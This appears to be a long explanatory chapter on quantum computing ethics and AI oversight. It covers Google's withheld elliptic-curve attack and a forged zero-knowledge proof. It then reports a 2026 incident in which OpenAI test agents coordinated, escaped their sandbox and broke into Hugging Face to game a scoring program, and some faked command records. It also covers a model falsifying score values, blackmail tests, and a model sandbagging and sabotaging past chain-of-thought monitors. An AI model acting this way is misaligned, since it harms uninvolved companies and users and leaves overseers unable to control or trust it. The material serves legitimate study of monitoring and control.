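Some writers on the ethics of quantum computing think quantum computers are opaque in a deeper way than neural networks are. They argue that because measurement destroys the amplitudes, nobody can recover how a particular run reached its result, or properly explain or justify a decision based on that result.

The physics is right, but the conclusion about explanations doesn't follow. People rarely need a record of a machine's internal states to explain its decision. When a phone company refused CK a contract, she needed to know which facts had counted against her and how much. A bank that used a quantum scoring program could find this out for an applicant by changing the income entered and rerunning the program. The applicant's data would still be on the bank's ordinary computers, and engineers could read the program, which is a list of known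 operations. If the output varied from run to run, the bank could repeat each run and compare the averages.

Researchers can work out the intermediate states of a small quantum computation in two ways. They can use an ordinary computer to calculate all the amplitudes at every step. They can also stop many identical runs on a real quantum computer at the same point, measure them in different ways and reconstruct the state from the statistics. In general, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits, so this second method fails for large machines.

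The claim is more convincing for quantum machine learning, in which a training program adjusts the operations of a quantum circuit much as it adjusts the weights of a neural network. Such a system could have both problems: people might be unable to interpret its settings, and nobody could look at its state between steps. Researchers can search a neural network's inner layers for recognisable concepts, but they would have much less to examine in a large quantum model. These systems are still experimental, and a public office that had to explain its decisions would have good reason not to use one.

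People trying to check quantum computers have also faced a more familiar problem, unpublished data. In 2019 Gil Kalai and colleagues asked Google for the error rates of individual two-qubit operations in its experiment that year. Google had used these rates to predict how well its machine would perform, and the predictions had been surprisingly accurate. Google released other data and promised several times to try to provide the rates, but never did. The critics eventually read approximate values off a published chart and could not reproduce Google's predictions. The fault may lie in their reconstruction, and Google could help settle the matter by publishing the original values. The team behind the first randomness experiment has put its data and code online.

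## Google's secret method for breaking encryption with a quantum computer

Mahadev's protocol protects someone who rents a quantum computer, but it doesn't protect other people if the renter uses the computer to read their messages. A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much of what people send over the internet. In March 2026, researchers at Google announced that a computer able to do this could be about 20 times smaller than earlier work had suggested. They kept their method secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it.

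### How elliptic-curve encryption works

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points whose coordinates satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 7, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a huge prime number. A rule called addition combines any two points into a third. Everybody starts from the same public point, G.

Suppose Alice secretly picks the number 3 and Bob secretly picks 5. Alice adds up three copies of G and sends Bob the result, 3G. Bob sends her 5G. Alice then adds up three copies of Bob's point, Bob adds up five copies of Alice's, and both get 15G, which their phones turn into a key for their messages. An eavesdropper sees 3G and 5G but not the secret numbers. She could find numbers this small by trying 1G, 2G, 3G and so on, but real ones have up to 256 binary digits. A phone can still compute its point in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling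 (2G, 4G, 8G), but an ordinary computer using the best known method needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to recover the secret number from that point.

Shor's algorithm works backwards much faster. Call Alice's public point A and her secret number d, so that A = dG. For any two numbers u and v,

uG + vA = (u + dv)G

The result stays the same whenever v goes up by 1 and u goes down by d. If d is 3, the pairs (7, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 2) all give 7G. A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of all the pairs, calculate the point for each, and make the amplitudes cancel for answers that don't fit the repeating pattern. An ordinary computer can then work out d from the measurement.

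*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of this kind of encryption, including websites, private messaging, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies. The encryption also provides digital signatures, which show that a message came from whoever holds the secret number. Someone who recovered a software company's secret number could send a malicious update that phones would accept as genuine.

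### Messages that someone records now

An eavesdropper can store the public values 3G and 5G and the encrypted messages today, then decrypt the messages once a quantum computer can find the secret number 3. Security experts call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed on 22 June, calls this a present risk to American data. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much encrypted traffic governments are storing.

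Most messages will be worthless by the time anyone can decrypt them. But a source who leaks a document to a journalist in 2026 could still go to prison for it in 2040, and a dissident's old messages could identify friends who never left the country. In an issue brief, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, lists freedom of expression and access to information among the rights that quantum technologies put at risk. Even before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break the encryption, a source may decide not to send a message because she expects somebody to decrypt it eventually.

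The first such machine would probably threaten selected people more than everyone at once. Based on Google's estimates, it would take about 20 minutes to break each key, or roughly 26,000 keys a year. Many messaging apps also change their keys often. Attacking several keys together would speed this up, but the owner would still have to choose targets, likely including dissidents and journalists' sources.

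### What Google published and what it withheld

Babbush and colleagues measured the attack mainly by how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and performing it on an error-corrected quantum computer requires a lot of resources. One version of the whole attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, while the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

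The researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, including those needed to correct errors. An earlier design needed about 9 million, though on a different type of hardware. The researchers allowed 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, so 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes. The machine could do half of this work before receiving the target's public key, leaving about nine minutes of work afterward. No machine near this size is known to exist, and the experiments with certified random numbers used 56 and 64 physical qubits.

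Google's team had published its earlier code-breaking circuits in full. This time it argued that the details could help attackers. It also argued that the public still needed to know how much computing an attack would take, because people who think an attack is far off may delay preparing for it. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that the company had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow its example. They compared the approach with ordinary computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish. In this case, however, the fix is to replace encryption across the world.

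### Proving a circuit without showing it

The colour-blind friend became convinced that the two balls differed without learning which was red. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives an example closer to what Google did. A program takes two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the total. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can produce a short proof that the program ran correctly on some pair of numbers and gave 5. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

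Google's program took a secret circuit as its input instead of the two numbers. It tried the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, counted the qubits and gates, and published upper limits on both counts. The random inputs came from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so Google could not simply pick inputs that the circuit happened to get right. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have about a one in 8,000 chance of passing all the tests.

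The proof covered a single component of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve. The whole attack uses this component 28 times. Each use also needs about 3 × 2¹⁶ extra Toffoli gates to look up one of the points in a table, so, as Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, explains,

gates for the whole attack = 28 × (gates for one addition + 3 × 2¹⁶)

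Google's smaller circuit used up to 2.7 million Toffoli gates, so the whole attack would need about 81 million, within the announced limit of 90 million. The number of qubits barely rises because each addition reuses the same ones. The proof did not cover the estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes, which depend on assumptions about future hardware that readers could examine in the paper.

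### The forged proof

On 17 April, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original checking software accepted it.

The circuit from Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits would not have worked on a quantum computer. To save computing time, Google's program skipped some checks on whether the secret input was properly formed. Ryan found that a malformed input could make the program carry out an operation without counting it. Another mistake let his circuit erase information, which quantum gates cannot do. Without the malformed input, the count would have been about 6 million Toffoli gates.

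The cryptography correctly proved that Google's program had accepted the circuit, but the program should have rejected it. Google corrected the program. Trail of Bits says the company's scientific claims were unaffected, but it warns that a zero-knowledge proof moves trust from the scientists to the people who write the checking software and the tools it runs on.

### The secret lasts two months

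By early June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, had published complete circuits that required almost the same resources, and code that anyone could run. The last column of the table shows the results of his formula for both teams' circuits.

| Circuit | Qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Toffoli gates, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
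| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

These figures are for the curve that Bitcoin uses. Schrottenloher also designed a version for any curve of the same size, including those that protect websites and messages, but it needs nearly 50% more gates.

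Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that the team had not expected the method to stay secret through the year. Google had already published the key idea in a paper on another quantum algorithm, which Schrottenloher had read.

*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to improve the component, which Google's announcement also prompted. More than 100 people took part with the help of AI agents, and a program tested every entry. By 26 July, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates in the best circuit was half of Google's figure. However, the contest task was slightly easier than the real attack because one of the two points was an ordinary known value. The real attack has to select that point from a table while the qubits are in a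 combination of states. A version adapted to the real attack was about a third below Google's figure, although the two teams still counted some resources differently.

The estimates kept falling. In late November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cited a design for the whole attack with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates, compared with Google's 70 million in March. The paper also showed how to divide the attack into 102 shorter runs of about 12 million gates each. Each run is then less likely to fail from an error, but the total computation is almost nine times what the paper allowed for the undivided attack.

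### Was the secrecy worth it?

The best argument for secrecy is that some vulnerable hardware takes years to replace. Gidney thinks it unlikely that anyone will have a code-breaking quantum computer within a few years, but he puts the chance above 10 percent. If someone did build one that soon, some companies would still be using vulnerable hardware, and details of the attack might help criminals more than defenders.

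But the details are useless to an attacker without a quantum computer, so the secret needed to last until somebody built one, and it lasted two months. An organisation able to build a computer with half a million qubits could presumably also hire people to design the circuits. Gidney now thinks that announcing a secret defeats its purpose, because it attracts attention and lets other researchers know that a solution exists. Criminals and governments also learn whom to threaten for the details. He concluded that "we should just publish openly."

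Google had itself published the main idea, so the reproduction doesn't show that every such secret would be uncovered as quickly. A secret can last much longer if nobody announces that it exists. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s. Outsiders reinvented it within a few years, but the government did not acknowledge GCHQ's work until 1997.

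The reproduction also confirmed that Google had told the truth. People planning new encryption had received the right figures two months before they could read a circuit that achieved them. Until then, they had to rely on Google's reputation more than it appeared, because the original checker accepted Ryan's false proof as well as Google's true one. Google can reply that publishing the checker allowed an outsider to find the mistakes and the company to correct them. That is a good defence of how it handled the proof, but it is also an argument for publishing the circuits.

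Trail of Bits does not object to a delay, but it points out that details are usually published about 30 days after a fix becomes available, and that a zero-knowledge proof is no substitute for eventually publishing them. A short delay with a fixed end would have been easier to defend than Google's open-ended secrecy. Changing the world's encryption will take many years, and throughout that time the public would have had to trust an estimate it could not fully examine.

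### Who would own the machine

The first owners of a code-breaking quantum computer will probably be a few rich states or companies, and the public may not know they have it. Britain kept secret until the 1970s that it had read German Enigma messages during the war. A government that could break today's encryption would have similar reasons for secrecy, and its targets could not hold it to account for a power they did not know about. Such unaccountable power would be domination in Pettit's sense even if the government never read their messages.

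The owner of such a computer could also take other people's property. About 1.7 million bitcoins are in an old format that leaves their public keys visible. Many of the people who own these coins have lost their secret numbers, so they cannot move the coins to safer encryption. Banks can often reverse fraudulent payments, but victims of cryptocurrency theft generally have no such remedy. Babbush and colleagues discuss letting governments license the recovery of abandoned coins, much like the salvage of sunken treasure. This could keep some of the money from criminals, but the licences would be worth most to those who could already afford a quantum computer.

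Access to quantum computing is unequal even for ordinary research. Digital Watch's *UNESCO report warns over global quantum research inequality* reports that nearly one in three researchers has no access to quantum research facilities. UNESCO surveyed 590 experts and analysed more than 1,300 events in 83 countries. Europe and North America hosted seven times as many of these events as Africa, according to CGTN (2026), and two-thirds of respondents named the cost of equipment as a major barrier. Women made up about 42 percent of early-career participants but only 12 percent of those in leadership roles. Event counts measure access only roughly, and most of these researchers have no interest in breaking codes. But people who never work with the machines are unlikely to have much say in how others use them. UNESCO's ethics commission, COMEST, also discussed unequal access in its 2025 report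 on the ethics of quantum computing.

One response is to let researchers use machines remotely. UNESCO is arranging for scientists in developing countries to use an IBM quantum computer in the United States. *Quantum Computing and the G-77*, a report on a large coalition of developing countries, groups the member countries by how they obtain access. Remote access helps research, but the machine's owner still decides who may connect and can withdraw permission.

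In 2024 Britain, Canada, France, Spain and the Netherlands restricted exports of quantum computers with at least 34 qubits and low enough error rates, and the United States adopted similar rules that September. New Scientist reported that researchers were puzzled by the number 34, and that the British government refused to explain it on grounds of national security. These controls might keep a quantum computer from a government that would use it against dissidents, but they don't restrain the countries that already have the technology, and they may make it harder for others to catch up.

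### Encryption that should survive a quantum computer

Post-quantum encryption could protect people no matter who owns a quantum computer. It runs on ordinary phones and computers, and relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly even with a quantum computer. The main standard uses a version of learning with errors, the problem that Mahadev's protocol also relies on.

In a toy version, only the last two digits of a number count, so 121 becomes 21. Bob's secret number is 37. He chooses three numbers, multiplies each by 37 and adds a small error to each result. He then publishes the pairs (23, 52), (64, 67) and (91, 69).

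1. Alice picks some of the pairs at random, say the first and third, and adds them up to get (14, 21).
2. To send a 0, she sends (14, 21). To send a 1, she first adds 50 to the second number and sends (14, 71).
3. Bob multiplies 14 by 37, which gives 18, and subtracts that from the second number. He gets 3 if Alice sent a 0 and 53 if she sent a 1.

The small errors leave Bob's result close to 0 or 50, so he can tell which bit she meant. An eavesdropper could try all 100 possible secrets here, but a real key contains hundreds of secret numbers, far too many to guess. Nobody has found a repeating pattern in these equations that a quantum computer could exploit the way Shor's algorithm does.

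A problem that seems hard can turn out to be easy. SIKE, a candidate that relied on a different problem, looked promising until 2022, when two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke it in 62 minutes on an ordinary computer, as Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports. Because SIKE's designers had published their method, others could find the flaw before SIKE became a standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Its publication list, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, shows that it is still assessing further signature methods.

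One precaution is to combine old and new encryption, so that an attacker has to break both. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that new NIST guidance allows this for particularly sensitive systems, though it takes more computing power.

The June executive order gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. It makes sense to change key exchange first, because an eavesdropper can record an exchange now and break it once she has a quantum computer, whereas she can't forge signatures until then. The remaining systems have until 2035, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. The budget office's instructions exclude national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues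 Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*, but the order requires a yearly report on their progress.

Other governments have similar plans. The European Union wants critical infrastructure to switch to post-quantum encryption by 2030, and Coker reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain have set milestones between 2028 and 2030. China is choosing its own algorithms and accepted proposals until June 2026, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare plan to finish by 2029, while Apple, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta have begun adding the new standards to their products. The messaging app Signal added post-quantum protection in 2023, and Apple's iMessage added it in 2024. A dissident can get this protection by updating an app, without understanding how it works, but she has to trust the app's maker and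 have a phone new enough to run the update.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether such plans are fast enough. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years until its sender changes to new encryption, and z the years until somebody has a code-breaking machine. Some messages will be exposed if

x + y > z

A newspaper that needs to protect its sources for 15 years and takes three years to switch to new encryption would need a quantum computer able to break its current encryption to be at least 18 years away. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that the 2031 deadline was "too late. Way too late", citing the danger that adversaries are already storing data. An earlier deadline would leave fewer messages exposed, but new encryption cannot protect those that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

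## OpenAI's agents and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents can already break into other people's systems, whereas Google's code-breaking circuits can't do harm until someone builds a large enough quantum computer. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not told them to do this and took about eight days to notice.

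Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the second account. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

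### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software so that it could decide which safeguards they needed before release. It used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

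The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not in fact let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on 8 July. That evening, an agent with an impossible task left a message in a shared service that the agents used to install software, and others found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited previously unknown security flaws, ran their own programs on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

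Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had obtained the flag.

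OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a cheat earns a high score, the model becomes more likely to cheat that way again. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI wanted the model to solve tasks but had trained it to get high scores, which is the kind of problem Wiener warned about.

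Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although no person had authorised anything.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
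| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 4–8 July | The shared service fails. OpenAI repairs it, which happens to delete the messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
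| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity, which it then connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others. The people who handled the failure in July did not know what the team had seen in late May, so they repaired the service without realising what the agents had been using it for. Similarly, Post Office staff corrected the duplicated cash deliveries for years without tracing them to the software.

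### Reading the chain of thought

OpenAI could have learned a lot from the agents' chains of thought. A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word, so to work through a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A complicated plan therefore tends to leave a written trace. Companies use other AI programs, called monitors, to read this text and alert people to signs of misbehaviour.

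OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote of the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." But OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so we can't tell from this claim how well its July monitors would have done.

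The text may also leave out important information, as in the experiment where models used hints without mentioning them. Training meant to fix this problem can make it worse. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

The amount of text was also a problem. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the records, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Greenblatt writes that these were all small, easily noticed tests, and that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, a false record made to fool a scoring program could also mislead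 a person.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent, so it does not depend on what the model writes. A recent example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models that appeared in July.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network passes a long list of numbers to the next. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words a given list makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps:

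1. Calculate how much a tiny change in each number at one layer would alter each number at the last layer, for that token and all later ones.
2. Average the results over 1,000 texts. This produces a table of numbers, J, which describes the layer's usual effect and leaves out the peculiarities of any one text.
3. Take the list h that the layer produces for a new text, multiply it by J, and multiply the result by W, the table that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for each token.

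Leaving out two steps that rescale the numbers, the formula is

token scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring tokens are a rough description, in words, of what the layer is working on.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the method showed that a higher first number made the model more likely to output "spider" and a higher second number "ant". If the layer produced (3, 1, 5), "spider" would score higher than "ant". The researchers could swap the two animals by changing the list to (1, 3, 5). The idea is the same in a real model, but each word corresponds to a pattern across thousands of numbers.

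The researchers tried such a swap on the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model normally completes with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but they found it in the middle layers with the lens. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. The model therefore used the pattern to reach its answer.

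In 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 54 percent of the time in the smallest of three models and 70 percent in the two larger ones. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then worked out the number of legs. If the pattern for "spider" simply contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

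The lens can also reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead typed false values into the file that held the score. As it did so, the lens showed the word "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that it could have used to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged.

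This is impressive work, but the lens gives only a partial view. The patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, and some of its results make no sense to anyone. It lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "manipulation" could appear whether a model is planning to manipulate somebody or has noticed somebody else doing so. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the patterns. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong language but went on writing fluent Spanish. A model might therefore carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without the lens showing anything, and Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that this kind of monitoring would be sufficient.

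Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. But nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can use the lens on models whose weights those companies keep private, so Hugging Face could not have used it on the agents that attacked it, even if it had known whose they were.

### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. These tests show that Astra can hide its behaviour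 when told to, not that it does so on its own initiative. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text.

The change is awkward for OpenAI because, as Gizmodo points out, several of its researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had put their names to a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

Some of the concern is about Astra's design. A standard language model passes each token through its layers once. Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses layers so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry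 standard for reasoning that people can monitor.

OpenAI says it relies mainly on alignment, which means training a model to pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. It treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection and has extended it to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It also wants ways to audit a model without relying on the chain of thought, and interpretability is an obvious candidate.

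OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but a model that reveals less of its reasoning might also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Anthropic's blackmail test suggests. OpenAI is asking people to rely more on the model's training while one of the main ways of checking the results is getting worse.

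### What OpenAI could stop

OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew what was happening. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and later locked away the research model's weights. But the attack on Hugging Face was already over when OpenAI began stopping the tests. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion itself.

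OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents can do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

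In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

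OpenAI deserves credit for these costly decisions, but it also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Requiring a safety case before training could tie that decision to evidence. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear industry has long used safety cases, and Marie Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that they could be useful for advanced AI. Requiring one only before release would have missed this incident, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model. A safety case for the July tests would have had to explain why the agents could not reach the internet, when an OpenAI team had seen agents reach it in May. Someone outside the company would still need the power to reject the safety case, since a developer can write a persuasive argument that overlooks a flaw.

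Another proposal is to put outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to it, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

METR's investigation suggests what such evaluators could contribute. The researchers saw more than a thousand unedited chains of thought, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes. The investigators also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders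 in again affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings.

An evaluator who needs the company's permission will always have that worry. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an air crash without the airline's consent. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. That would be a good start, but the investigators would be comparable to the safety board only if a law gave them access.

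### Loss of control or a badly contained test?

There are good reasons to call this a badly contained test. OpenAI had asked its models to attack software, reduced the usual safeguards, set some impossible tasks and left the monitors off. When the models were later retested with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

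But for about eight days OpenAI did not know that it needed to stop its agents. Nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face, and some went ahead after writing that the attack was probably outside their task. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that models like these make loss of control possible. In this case, OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents because it had contained them badly.

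OpenAI had warning signs for six weeks before the break-in, and another agent got past its restrictions two months afterwards, when security was already much tighter. Anthropic has reported similar escapes. Calling the break-in a badly contained test makes the problem sound easier to fix than it has been. Even a hundredfold improvement is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents and any one of them can leave instructions for the others.

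### The people whose systems the agents entered

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. It detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. But it did not know whose model was responsible and had no sure way to find out unless OpenAI came forward. OpenAI did so within about a day of linking its model to the intrusion.

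The agents took over part of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data, but that assurance does not cover the customers of other companies.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record predicted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that the incident would raise questions about liability and about what companies must disclose. Laws against hacking generally punish people who intend to enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended that. A civil claim for negligence might have a better chance, since OpenAI has admitted that some early signs should have prompted a faster response.

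The measures in OpenAI's account cover its own security, training and procedures, but do not include compensation. Hugging Face can negotiate with OpenAI or take it to court. A user whose private data the agents copied would first have to learn about it from one of the two companies.

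## The dispute between Anthropic and the US government over limits on use

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. A system that reliably followed orders would avoid that problem, but someone would have to decide whose orders it followed. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) disagreed over that question in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work.

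### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for military customers let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

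In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing rules. A better model might be reliable enough for warfare, but it would also make the surveillance problem worse.

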